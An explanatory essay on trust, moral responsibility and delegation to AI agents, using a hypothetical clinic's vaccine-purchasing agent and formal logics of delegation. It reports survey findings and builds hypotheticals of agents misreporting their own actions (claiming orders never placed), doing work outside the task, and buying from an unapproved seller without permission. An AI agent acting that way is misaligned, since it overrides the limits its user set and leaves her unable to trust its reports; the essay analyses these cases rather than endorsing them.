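# Trust and moral responsibility in delegating tasks to artificial agents

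## What do trust, moral responsibility and delegation mean?

Delegation means giving another party a task that serves one's own goal, with some freedom over how to do it. A head teacher delegates the timetable to a deputy, and a traveller delegates the choice of route to a taxi driver. People now delegate to software as well. Delegation always raises the questions of whether the person who hands over the task (the delegator) can trust the party who receives it (the delegate), and who is morally responsible for what the delegate does. The answers depend on what is meant by "trust" and "responsibility", since both words have several everyday meanings.

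### Artificial agents and the tasks people give them

An artificial agent is a software system or robot that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal without step-by-step instruction. Most agents now in the news run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, connected to tools such as email or a company's ordering system. Engineers often call them autonomous, which can mislead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), autonomy in computer science tends to mean the ability to perform complex tasks for long periods in unpredictable surroundings without human involvement. In moral philosophy, it can mean acting on thoughts and motives that are authentically one's own, which a program might not do at all, even if it is highly autonomous in the computer science sense.

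People usually give an AI agent a short, vague instruction ("fix a piece of code"). The agent then interprets it, makes a plan, chooses actions as it goes and decides how to report back, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026). Each stage can go wrong. The researchers gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 6,623 complaints about how an agent had handled a task. In 1.8% of the complaints the agent had made a plan the user didn't expect, in 7.5% it had done work outside the task, and in 10.3% it had misreported its own actions, for instance by claiming work it had never done. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. These are shares of complaints, from forums where programmers are heavily represented, so they don't show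 how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought the failures they rated most serious were also the hardest to notice.

Mara, a hypothetical clinic manager, uses a purchasing agent, a program that tracks supplies and buys more. She gives it two instructions about vaccines: keep at least 200 doses in stock, and place each order with the approved supplier by Friday. Real companies are already moving supply chain decisions from staff to artificial agents, as *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes.

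Mara's first instruction sets a goal for the state of the clinic's fridge, and her second prescribes an action. An early analysis, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999), covers both. It defines delegation as agent A needing or liking an action of agent B and including it in A's own plan. The paper writes this as Delegates(A, B, τ), where the task τ is a pair (α, g) of an action α and the result g that the action produces. Delegation is closed if the delegator specifies the whole task and leaves B only the execution, and open if she specifies very little, perhaps just a result, and leaves B to find the means. "Keep at least 200 doses" is very open, since the agent has to work out how much to order and how often. The Friday instruction is much nearer to closed, although the agent still chooses the hour and the quantity.

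A delegator may have to leave a task open. Falcone and Castelfranchi observe that she often can't specify it fully, because doing it well takes local and up-to-date knowledge that she lacks. On Monday, for example, Mara doesn't know how many patients will come on Thursday. Falcone and Castelfranchi also list four possibilities for who checks the result: the delegate, a third party, the delegator, or nobody. In the clinic, Mara could read the agent's own stock report, send a nurse to count the boxes, count them herself, or leave the stock unchecked.

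Some writers think delegation involves more than giving the delegate a place in the delegator's plan. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that delegating means not only dividing up a job but also assigning authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the outcome. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, treats this as the special form that delegation takes in organisations, where the delegator also empowers the delegate and passes on resources and some of her duty. Mara can give a program a login and a budget, but it is much less clear whether the program can relieve her of a duty.

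### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. Mara relies on the vaccine fridge to stay cold if she plans around it doing so, even if she isn't certain that it will. If the compressor fails, she will be disappointed, and perhaps furious, but it would be odd for her to think the fridge had wronged her.

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) distinguishes trust, which is reliance on someone's good will, from other kinds of reliance. People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied only on his habits. People often rely on someone in both ways. A customer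 may rely on a shopkeeper's love of profit to keep poison off the shelves and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

Many later philosophers kept the idea that trust can be betrayed but dropped the phrase about being let down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that this was a mistake, and its examples are persuasive. A climber whose partner drops the rope does not feel betrayed. A journal editor is let down when an author misses a deadline, but may well feel betrayed if the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, because that arrangement called for some loyalty. So the better test of trust is whether a failure could count as letting someone down. This less demanding test also suits software better, since few people would accuse a purchasing program of betrayal. Philosophers disagree about whether machines can meet even this standard, or whether people only ever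 rely on them without trusting them.

Philosophers also disagree about what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Baier's answer is good will, while others propose a commitment or a moral obligation. Deflationary accounts hold that nothing needs to be added. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls risk-assessment views, Mara trusts the agent if she judges the risk of relying on it to be low and relies on it for that reason. Critics object that this erases the difference between trusting and relying.

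The form of trust is less disputed. People seldom trust each other with everything. Usually A trusts B to do X, which is a three-place relation between a trustor, a trustee and a task. (In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C.) Mara may trust the agent to reorder vaccine but not to choose between two brands of it. The task also limits what the trustee may do. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better. Even if she means well, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents left her in charge of the child, not the decor. The Reddit complaints about agents that go outside their task are about the same kind of overreach.

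Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the trustee, such as competence, that warrant trusting it with a given task. Either can exist without the other, so the question "Was Mara right to trust the agent?" can be read in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is rational on the evidence or for some other good reason, from well-grounded trust, in which the trustee is trustworthy. Mara could have excellent evidence that an agent is trustworthy when it isn't, or she could trust a trustworthy agent without any evidence. Engineers have a related ideal, calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the trustee performs the task.

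### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a story about a sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has more than one meaning. In the story, which *Hart on Responsibility* quotes, the captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but he got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone aboard. The first "responsible" means that keeping them safe was his job, and the second means that he caused the loss.

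Task responsibility means being the one who is supposed to see that something happens. Causal responsibility means having brought something about, which doesn't require a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car breaking down. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for justification. Someone can be causally responsible for something without being morally responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it but may not deserve blame. The same entry warns that in ordinary speech "a moral responsibility" often means an obligation to do something rather than credit or fault for something already done, as when people say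 that one country has a moral responsibility to help another.

Task responsibility looks forward in this way, to what someone still has to bring about. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, take their account of it from the political theorist Robert Goodin. To see to it that something happens, a person must satisfy herself that some process is under way that will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and step in when it no longer seems likely to succeed. She doesn't have to do the thing herself. Mara can therefore hand all the ordering to her agent and remain responsible for the vaccine supply, a responsibility she meets by supervising the agent. Even if she supervises it perfectly, she can still run out of vaccine. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of a public transport company director who hires qualified drivers, buys safe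 vehicles and has them maintained. If a storm then causes a crash, the director has fully met the responsibility, even though the passengers were not safe.

Blame is only one part of moral responsibility for what has already happened. Suppose a man slaps someone in the middle of a conversation. The victim may fairly ask why, even if it turns out that the man has a condition that causes sudden seizures and blame would be out of place. According to van de Poel and Sand, demanding an explanation requires only a reasonable suspicion that the person was in control. The man might also owe some repair, such as calling a doctor, without being at fault.

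Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The control condition asks whether the person had enough influence over what happened, and the knowledge condition asks whether she was sufficiently aware of what she was doing and what could follow. Philosophers disagree about how much control is enough. Van de Poel and Sand side with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who don't require that the person could have acted otherwise. They require only that the action came from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons and that the outcome depended, in the right way, on what she did.

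The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on the belt falls and breaks her arm. He seems to have an excuse, because he didn't know what he was doing. But suppose a conspicuous sign above the button warned about the treadmill, and he never bothered to read it. Most philosophers think that ignorance doesn't excuse a person who is at fault for it, or at least not fully. For consequences, the usual standard is what a person could reasonably have foreseen, even if she didn't think of it. Some writers fear that artificial agents will cause harms for which nobody meets both conditions, which they call a responsibility gap.

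### The week the clinic runs out

One week Mara's fridge has no vaccine, and patients go home without their shots. The clinic's director wants to know whether Mara was right to trust the agent, and who is responsible. These are separate questions. The first is about the evidence Mara had when she left the task to the agent, and how fit the agent was for it. The second concerns everyone who contributed to the shortage, including people Mara has never met.

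We don't yet know why the fridge is empty, and the reason affects both whether Mara was right to trust the agent and who is to blame. Suppose the agent kept the fridge full for two years, and Mara checked the count every week. Then its maker installed an update that the maker knew was faulty, told no one, and the agent stopped ordering. Mara's trust was justified by everything she could see, but it was no longer well-grounded, because the agent was no longer fit for the task. She was right to trust it in the sense that concerns her own judgment, and the maker is to blame.

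Or suppose the agent ordered early enough, but a flood closed the only road. Mara was right to trust the agent on either reading, and perhaps nobody is to blame.

In a third version, Mara had twice caught the agent reporting orders it had never placed, and she carried on without checking. She was wrong to trust it and is probably to blame for the shortage, but for different reasons. Her trust was unjustified because the evidence was against it. She is to blame only if she could have checked and either knew what might happen if she didn't or was at fault for not knowing. If the supplier had mistakenly sent a spare crate that week, there would have been no shortage for anyone to answer for, but her trust would have been just as unjustified.

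## Are trust and responsibility about actions, goals or both?

The director of Mara's clinic could complain that no order went out by Friday or that there is no vaccine in the fridge. The first complaint is about an action, and the second is about a goal, a state of the world that somebody wanted. Either complaint could concern trust ("you trusted it to order on time") or responsibility ("it was responsible for keeping us stocked"), so trust and responsibility both seem to apply to actions and goals. Logicians have built formal languages for both, with symbols for actions and for goals, which makes it possible to compare them. One difference is that someone can be responsible for an action or a state of the world separately, while logics of trust combine the two; in them, Mara trusts the agent to do something so that something else will come about.

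### Responsibility for an action or for a state

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, write S_x A for "x is responsible for achieving the state A" and T_x α for "x is responsible for the action α being done". Let V be the state in which the fridge holds at least 200 doses, and let ω be the action of ordering from the approved supplier by Friday. Mara's two instructions then call for S_agent V and T_agent ω. Neither formula implies the other. T_agent ω also doesn't imply that the agent places the order itself, since it could have another program do so. When it matters who acts, Norman and Reed attach the doer's name to the action, so T_agent ω^agent means the agent is responsible for doing the ordering itself.

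One axiom of the logic concerns success:

S_x A → A

If x is responsible for achieving A, then A is the case, and if x is responsible for α being done, then α is done. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "responsible". Hart's drunken captain was responsible for his passengers' safety in the sense that it was his job, but "S_captain Safety" is false because the ship sank. The formula is closer to "x has duly seen to it that A". The converse doesn't hold, since a fridge can be full without the agent having filled it.

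Another axiom concerns delegation:

S_x S_y A → S_x A

If x is responsible for y's being responsible for A, then x is responsible for A. The logician Brian Chellas introduced an axiom of this kind, which goes back to the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* ("whoever acts through another acts himself"). The matching axiom for actions is S_x T_y α → T_x α. In Norman and Reed's example, an employee has to submit a report but lacks the resources, so she orders a subordinate to do it. Once the subordinate has submitted the report, the employee has met her own obligation.

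The subordinate is responsible too, because S_x T_y α implies T_y α by the success axiom. In this logic, delegating a task makes another party responsible without relieving the delegator. If all goes well, Mara and her agent are both responsible for the full fridge.

Some logics of action don't allow the delegation axiom. In the one that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed, S_x S_y A is false whenever x and y are different agents. They treat agents' choices as independent, meaning that any combination of choices is possible, so no agent can settle what another will see to. For Norman and Reed, it is enough that x had the authority to give y a command and gave it, and that y carried it out properly.

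This account of "properly" comes from the philosopher C. L. Hamblin, who wrote a book on imperatives. Hamblin noticed that a command can come true without anyone obeying it. If Mara tells a nurse to close the window and a gust of wind slams it shut, the command has been satisfied "extensionally", meaning only that what she commanded has happened. For "whole-hearted" satisfaction, the nurse must at every moment after the command have a plan that would make it come true, and act on it. The plan may be partial, since nobody can decide every future action in advance. Under Hamblin's test, a command isn't whole-heartedly satisfied if certain excuses or doubts apply, such as that it "only came about by accident" or would have come about anyway.

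Norman and Reed infer that the delegator is responsible for the delegate's responsibility when the delegate has satisfied the command whole-heartedly. The delegation axiom then makes the delegator responsible for the action.

### Trust in an action for the sake of a goal

A formula for trust can start from one for reliance. In *Delegation as a communicative act*, Longin and Nguyen say that agent i relies on agent j when i intends that j will perform an action α so that a goal φ will be achieved. They treat reliance as one ingredient of delegation and leave open whether delegation also requires trust. Their formula, Rely(i, j, α), leaves out the goal and means only that i wants j to do α next. It is the same whether Mara wants the order placed to keep patients healthy or to use up her budget before the end of the year.

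Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, keep the goal. They formalise Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of trust. On that theory, i trusts j with an action α for the sake of a goal φ exactly when four conditions hold:

1. φ is something that i wants to come about;
2. i thinks j can do α;
3. i thinks that α, done by j, would bring φ about (this is j's "power");
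4. i thinks j means to do α.

Mara wants the fridge stocked. She believes the agent can place the order, that placing it will keep the fridge stocked, and that the agent intends to place it. If she didn't care whether the fridge was stocked, she would only be predicting what the agent will do. If she didn't think ordering would keep the fridge stocked, she might expect the agent to place the order but wouldn't trust it to keep the fridge stocked.

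In Herzig's *A minimal logic of trust*, an agent is willing to do an action if it tries to change what the action changes and doesn't try to change what the action leaves alone. A purchasing program can meet that condition without having a mind, though it may seem odd to speak of a program's intentions.

Hübner, Lorini and colleagues shorten the list in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*. In their logic, an agent that can do something and intends to do it will do it, so trust requires only a goal and two beliefs: that j will act, and that the act will achieve the goal. These beliefs can differ in strength. They tried the definition out in a simulation in which programs ask each other to value paintings. An appraiser might always reply but know little about the period, or know the period well but seldom reply.

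In this notation, Mara's two instructions fill two places in the single relation Trust(Mara, agent, ω, V). The Friday instruction supplies the action and the stock instruction supplies the goal. In Norman and Reed's notation, they were two separate formulas. Norman and Reed regard this separation as an advantage over Castelfranchi and Falcone's approach because it lets a delegator ask for an act without mentioning the outcome, or for an outcome without mentioning the means. Falcone and Castelfranchi think that delegating an action always means delegating some result of it, and that delegating a result always means delegating at least one action, even if the delegator has no idea which.

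The four conditions don't quite capture that last case. If Mara had given only the instruction to keep the fridge stocked, she might have no particular action in mind. She would believe only that the agent can and will do something that keeps the fridge stocked. This belief is weaker than the one in the definition, which names a specific action. Yet this kind of trust is probably the most common in open delegation, where the delegate is left to find the means.

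The reverse case is easier. Suppose Mara inherited the Friday rule from her predecessor and never learned what it was for. The agent can still be responsible for ordering by Friday. A defender of the four conditions can argue that Mara can also trust it to do so, even though she has no further goal that the rule serves, because her goal is simply that the order goes out by Friday. The action and the goal are then the same, so the definition still applies.

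### When the action and the goal come apart

Usually the agent orders on time and the fridge stays full. Whether Mara's trust, or the agent's responsibility, concerns the order or the stock matters only when one turns out as she wanted and the other doesn't.

Suppose the agent orders 300 doses from the approved supplier on Thursday, but the supplier sends only 80. T_agent ω is true as far as the order goes, but V is false, so S_agent V is also false by the success axiom. Mara was right that the agent would act but wrong that acting would keep the fridge stocked. Whether the agent let her down depends on how much she had asked it to do.

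*Responsibility for Societies of Agents* (Conte and Paolucci, 2004) gives an example that helps show how far responsibility for a task extends. Mary agrees to send an urgent fax for her colleague John. Her task includes waiting for the machine to confirm that every page went through, and resending the fax if it didn't. It doesn't include phoning the recipient to ask whether the fax is readable, unless John asked for that too. By the same standard, ordering vaccine includes reading the supplier's confirmation but not phoning the warehouse. If the confirmation showed 80 doses, the agent should have noticed. But Mara also gave the agent the much larger task of keeping the stock up, so it should have warned her or placed another order.

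Hamblin recognised that we sometimes say of someone who fails, "He did everything he could," but his formal definition is stricter. It requires the delegate to have a plan that makes the command come true in every possible world in which the delegate follows it. No purchasing agent has such a plan for keeping a fridge full, because suppliers can fail. The third condition for trust is too strict in the same way. In Herzig and colleagues' formula, j has the power to achieve φ by doing α only if φ is true after every possible performance of α. If we take the formula literally, Mara could trust the agent only if she believed that ordering never fails, which would be foolish. Herzig and colleagues mention that the condition could instead require only that the action make the goal more likely. Hamblin's definition could be loosened in the same way.

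Now suppose the approved supplier has run out, and the agent buys 300 doses from an unapproved reseller. V is true and the agent brought it about, so there is a good case that S_agent V is true, although T_agent ω is false. Falcone and Castelfranchi call it "critical help" when a delegate achieves the result the delegator wanted but changes the plan. They consider this valuable because the delegator's plan may be useless or even dangerous. But they also note a drawback, which is that agents obey less readily as they get better at solving problems for themselves.

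Mara wouldn't welcome this change of plan. She insisted on the approved supplier because it keeps vaccine cold on the way, and nobody knows whether the reseller does. The agent also didn't have her permission. In Longin and Nguyen's account of delegation by request, the delegator permits a specific action that the delegate was previously forbidden to do, so permission to buy from the approved supplier doesn't extend to buying from the reseller.

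Norman and Reed's notation distinguishes several strengths of responsibility for *not* doing something. Let β be the action of buying from an unapproved seller. T_agent ¬β^agent means that the agent is responsible for not buying from such a seller itself, which they call forbearance. T_agent ¬β means that the agent is responsible for nobody doing so, which they call interdiction. If the agent got a second program to place the order with the reseller, it would technically have followed an instruction to forbear, since it bought nothing itself, but not an instruction to interdict. The agent can also be responsible for the absence of a state, such as the reseller's vaccine being in the fridge, regardless of who put it there.

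Trust can also cover things the trustee is supposed not to do. Herzig gives the example of TousAntiCovid, a French contact-tracing app from the pandemic. He trusted it to store his contacts and not to reveal his location to the police. Mara may likewise trust the agent to fill the fridge and to avoid unapproved sellers. When it buys from the reseller, she gets the stock she wanted, but the agent has still let her down.

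In a third case, a fault stops the agent from ordering, but a neighbouring clinic closes for repairs and moves its 300 doses into Mara's fridge, so V is true. The stock instruction has been satisfied extensionally but not whole-heartedly, and the logic doesn't allow us to infer S_agent V from V. Mara's trust wasn't fulfilled either, because she believed that the agent would order and it didn't, although she has lost nothing and may never find out. If she had known about the other clinic's plans, she could have been sure of a full fridge without trusting the agent.

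The lucky delivery is the best evidence that trust and responsibility have a common structure. In both, the goal has to come true through something the agent does.

### Trust without a task, and responsibility without a goal

One limit of the common structure is that people often say they trust someone without saying what with. Some philosophers think this is a basic form of trust, not shorthand for trusting someone with a particular task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* cites Karen Jones, who objects that analyses with a trustor, a trustee and a task leave out what she calls "basal trust", which terror often undermines. A commuter who walks through a crowded station without watching the strangers around her may have this kind of trust. She isn't counting on any of them to perform a task, and she may be unable to say what she trusts them to do.

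The formal account can explain part of this. Herzig and colleagues distinguish "occurrent" trust, in which the trustor has the goal now and expects the trustee to act now, from "dispositional" trust, in which the trustor only has to think she might have the goal one day and believe that, under suitable conditions, the trustee would be able and willing to act. So Mara can trust a seller she has never ordered from. But each statement of dispositional trust still names an action and a goal, and no list of such statements seems to describe the commuter's trust. She does trust the strangers not to attack her, but that sounds like something she would think of only after an attack.

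Moral responsibility doesn't have a form like this. We can praise, blame or question a nurse only for something she did or let happen. Calling her "a responsible nurse" describes her character. This difference between trust and responsibility hardly matters for a purchasing agent, since people acquire such programs for particular tasks.

Someone can be responsible for an outcome that was nobody's goal. Suppose Mara's agent orders so much vaccine that the clinic in the next town gets none. The agent has done what she asked, and her fridge is full. Mara didn't want the other clinic to go short, and perhaps never thought about it. If she had no goal concerning that clinic, and would never have had one, then by the four conditions she didn't trust the agent to do anything for it, so the shortage didn't breach her trust. Someone may still be responsible for the shortage.

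Conte and Paolucci define an agent x as responsible for a state s when x can prevent s, and as *socially* responsible when x can prevent or reduce s and s harms somebody. The agent need not have intended, foreseen or caused the harm. Bystanders who watch a robbery and do nothing share responsibility for the victim's injuries, and parents are responsible for damage their children do. Tasks bring new responsibilities of this sort. If Mary breaks the fax machine while sending John's fax, she is to blame, although she never promised to look after the machine.

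Such a responsibility can override the task. In another of Conte and Paolucci's examples, John has agreed to take the dog out, but then notices threatening men outside the house, where his young sister would be alone if he left. He should stay, and he is probably not accountable for what the dog then does indoors. If he left, he would be accountable for a burglary. The task John accepted therefore doesn't by itself determine what he is responsible for.

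The definition is too broad. A stranger with a spare crate of vaccine in her garage could have prevented Mara's shortage, but it would be strange to hold her responsible. Conte and Paolucci partly answer this by counting the mental power to foresee harm, along with physical and institutional power, as part of the power to prevent it, and by allowing extenuating factors to lower the degree of responsibility. The stranger did not know about the shortage and could not have foreseen it. But this answer brings back something very like the knowledge condition, which the first definition seemed to do without. Even a stricter definition leaves the cases of the bystanders and the broken fax machine, and neither fits an account on which people are responsible only for the tasks and goals given to them.

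Norman and Reed deliberately leave side effects out of their logic. They don't want an axiom to fix an action's consequences, because those depend on how the world works. Their example is a fatal air crash that follows a failure of the automated control system. To decide that the manufacturer was responsible, an inquiry needs a causal model specific to aircraft, and it can't simply blame the designers if testing might have caught the fault. Norman and Reed therefore distinguish what an agent is responsible for after receiving a command, which their logic covers, from what someone can *hold* it responsible for, which also requires causal reasoning. Much of moral responsibility is of this second kind, so their logic doesn't cover it.

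### Tasks left undone

The success axiom causes a more surprising problem. Under this axiom, S_agent V implies V, so when the fridge is empty, the agent is not responsible for the stock, in this sense of "responsible". Mara isn't either, since S_Mara V is false for the same reason. If the director asked who was responsible for keeping the fridge full, the answer would be "nobody" every time it was empty.

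Perhaps the director should ask instead who is responsible for the order *not* going out. Norman and Reed's notation for forbearance doesn't fit an agent that has merely crashed. They stress that someone who just happens not to do an action is not thereby responsible for not doing it. So the logic has formulas for an agent holding back an order and for no order going out, but none for negligence, where somebody is answerable for failing to act.

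Norman and Reed's account also covers the undone task. When x commands y to see to α, the command creates a social commitment of y to x, which exists whether or not y keeps it. They don't use the word "responsible" for this, but Conte and Paolucci do. In what they call task-based responsibility, x has an obligation to another agent z to do a task, and z counts upon x to do it. Counting upon someone is more than relying on them, because z believes that x has the obligation and knows z is counting on it. So z stops worrying about the task. If x then fails, z can lose the effort spent on finding and engaging x, alternatives that may no longer be available, and any other plans that depended on the result. Mara, for example, has paid for the agent, given the nurse who used to do the ordering other work, and booked patients in for Thursday.

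This is much closer to trust, which can also persist when the thing it concerns fails, at least until the failure is discovered. Herzig, following Castelfranchi and Falcone, describes trust as believing without knowing, so the belief may be wrong. Logics of belief and of obligation therefore have no success axiom. Mara can believe that the order will go out when it won't, and the agent or its maker can have an obligation to see that it does and fail to meet it. Mara's trust corresponds to an obligation of this kind, while the success-based S and T correspond to trust that has turned out well.

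A different logic might give S a weaker meaning, so that the captain is responsible for his passengers' safety even as the ship sinks. But without the success axiom, we couldn't conclude from the employee's responsibility for the report that anyone had submitted it. Norman and Reed wanted a logic in which a delegator can work out that giving a command will get the job done. It seems better to keep both notions and give them different names.

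### Chains of delegation

Those given a task often delegate it in turn. Suppose Mara's agent hands the vaccine delivery to a second program that books couriers. If D is the state in which the vaccine has arrived, the chain is S_Mara S_agent S_booking D. Applying the delegation axiom twice gives S_Mara D. The same reasoning works for a chain of any length, so the person at the top is still responsible for the result.

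What someone is responsible for may change as responsibility passes from the delegate up to the delegator, though, when time passes between their acts. Norman and Reed consider a mental health consultant who releases a patient from a closed psychiatric ward. The patient goes home and murders his family. Under a cautious version of the delegation axiom, the consultant is responsible for the possibility that the family would be murdered. Under a stronger version, it is possible that the consultant is responsible for the murder itself. Norman and Reed think that the cautious version fits a charge of negligence, which would also depend on whether the consultant knew of the danger, and that the stronger one would support a charge as grave as manslaughter. They argue that legal systems don't generally accept the stronger version. Under the cautious version, if Mara let the agent choose its own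 helpers, she would be responsible for the risk she created, even if she isn't responsible for each thing the helpers later do.

Trust isn't transitive. If it were, Mara would trust the booking program whenever she trusted the agent and the agent trusted the program. Falcone and Castelfranchi give a counterexample in *Transitivity in Trust*. You trust your doctor as a doctor, and you know that she trusts a certain mechanic. If she is naive about cars and mechanics often swindle her, you have no reason to trust that mechanic.

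Keeping the task the same doesn't solve the problem. John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings, and Mary trusts Peter to do the same. For John to trust Peter on that basis, he has to believe that Mary trusts Peter and that she is as good at judging organisers as she is at organising. Often she will be, but judging is a different skill. John's trust depends on what he believes about Mary, whether or not she really trusts Peter.

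Even if Mary is an excellent judge, John may have reason to hesitate to trust Peter. Trust involves a belief about willingness as well as competence, and Peter's willingness may depend on who is asking. He might work hard for Mary because she is an old friend, but owe John nothing. Mary's trust may itself make Peter try harder, while John's might not. If Peter works for money, though, John can become another customer. Falcone and Castelfranchi also point out that when Mary gives Peter only part of the job, such as registration, she may step in whenever he makes a mistake. John would have to do that himself if he dealt with Peter directly. Mara's agent might likewise be correcting the booking program's errors without her knowing.

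Some computer security researchers are glad that trust isn't transitive and worry about systems that treat it as if it were. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an impossible world*, notes that when researchers analyze security protocols, trust usually stands in for certain knowledge, so the less users have to trust, the better. Users lose control of the risks they run when trust passes along a chain without their consent, and they may not even know about those risks. Mara could easily be in this position, since perhaps nobody told her that there is a booking program.

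*Normative trust as an equivalence relation* dissents, treating trust as symmetric and transitive when it works as it should. On this view, one-sided trust, such as that between a child and a caregiver, exists but is not fully functional. This ideal may be plausible for a circle of friends, but it is much less plausible for a manager and two programs, where nobody expects the trust to be mutual. The essay's claim that reliance is transitive as a matter of fact is more useful. If Mara relies on the agent for vaccine and the agent relies on the booking program, then Mara relies on the booking program, whatever she thinks of it and even if she has never heard of it.

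So responsibility is like reliance here, and unlike trust. But the comparison with trust is a little unfair, because the delegation axiom connects Mara with the vaccine, while transitive trust would connect her with the booking program. A closer counterpart to the axiom would be that if Mara trusts the agent to get somebody to deliver the vaccine, then she expects the vaccine to arrive. She can reasonably expect that without having an opinion about the courier.

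Sometimes a delegator trusts one delegate and doesn't want the task to go any further. In one of Norman and Reed's examples, a manager wants a report from the best writer on the team. She can command him to be responsible for the report and not to be responsible for anyone else's being responsible for it. The writer would disobey only if he handed the work over himself, not if a colleague happened to be working on the same report already. Mara could restrict her agent in the same way, so that she would have one program to judge instead of a chain of them.

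## Does trusting an agent with a task mean holding it responsible?

Mara can believe that her purchasing agent will place the order without thinking that it would be to blame if it didn't. Some philosophers think that such a belief isn't yet trust. In their view, trusting someone with a task includes holding them responsible for it, which leads to an argument that nobody can rightly trust a machine:

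1. To trust someone with a task, and not merely rely on them, is to hold them responsible for it.
2. Only a morally responsible agent can fittingly be held responsible.
3. Artificial agents are not morally responsible.
4. So people can rely on artificial agents, but it is never fitting to trust them.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) report in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that arguments like this are common in the literature on AI. The usual version is that machines can't be trustworthy because they have no motives, good will or moral obligations. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense". As Zanotti and colleagues explain his complaint, machines can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and asking which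 they are is like asking what colour a number is.

The conclusion is about what is fitting, so people may still trust machines by mistake. Someone who swears at a jammed printer may briefly be holding it responsible, although the printer doesn't deserve it.

### Resentment, commitment and a perfect record

The case for the first premise begins with P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which is about free will, not trust. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second person. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar feelings "reactive attitudes", because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show us. We sometimes suspend these attitudes towards a person, for example if he is severely deranged, and see him as someone to manage or treat. For Strawson, holding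 people responsible largely consists of being open to reactive attitudes towards them.

In 1994 Richard Holton used this idea to explain trust. He called the outlook in which we are open to reactive attitudes the "participant stance" and argued that trust is reliance from that stance. If you trust someone to do something, you rely on them to do it and are ready to feel betrayed if they don't and grateful if they do. Holton imagines a climber who can take either the rope or her companion's hand. She may think them equally reliable, but taking the hand is an act of trust and advances their relationship a little. The first premise follows almost immediately, since being ready to resent a failure is a way of holding someone responsible.

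Holton treats the good of the relationship as a reason to trust. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that this is puzzling because reliance responds to practical reasons and trust doesn't. If the clinic's director offered Mara a bonus for using the agent, she would have a reason to rely on it, but the bonus couldn't make her trust it.

A readiness for certain feelings probably isn't what turns reliance into trust, either. A customer whose mortgage payment bounces after a server failure may stop trusting her bank without feeling betrayed. Betrayal is also possible without trust. Katherine Hawley gives the example of Jesus, who knew that Judas would betray him and so can't have trusted him to be loyal.

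Hawley's own account, from 2014, supports the first premise without appealing to feelings. On this account, you trust someone to do something when you believe she has a commitment to do it and you rely on her to meet it. You distrust her when you believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. If she has no commitment, neither attitude makes sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who reliably brings too much lunch to work. You might come to depend on his leftovers, but if he brings the right amount one day, you can't complain, because he never committed to feeding you.

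Mara may be in the same position as the person waiting for leftovers. Her agent can write "I will place the order on Thursday", but it is doubtful that this commits the program to anything. If it doesn't, then on Hawley's account Mara can neither trust nor distrust the agent. Yet if she had twice caught it reporting orders it had never placed, most people would say she had good reason to distrust it.

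Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational ... Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, defends the link between trust and responsibility with an example. Jack has done a task every time Jill asked him, and Jill knows nothing else about him. Buechner thinks she shouldn't trust him to do it again, since he may have done it each time only because he felt like it, and next time he may not feel like it. So for Jill to trust Jack, he must be responsible for the task and know that he is. Then he can't excuse himself by saying the task wasn't his to do.

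The story shows only that a perfect record can be poor evidence, and the first premise needs more than that. Suppose Jill learns that Jack loves this task and always will. She can now predict him very well, although he still owes her nothing. It is unclear whether she trusts him, just as it is unclear whether Kant's neighbours could have trusted him to walk past at the usual time, so the story doesn't settle the matter. The story is also less convincing if Jack is a program. After two years of full fridges, Mara should worry mainly that the next update will change how the agent behaves, and she would still have that worry if the agent had an obligation.

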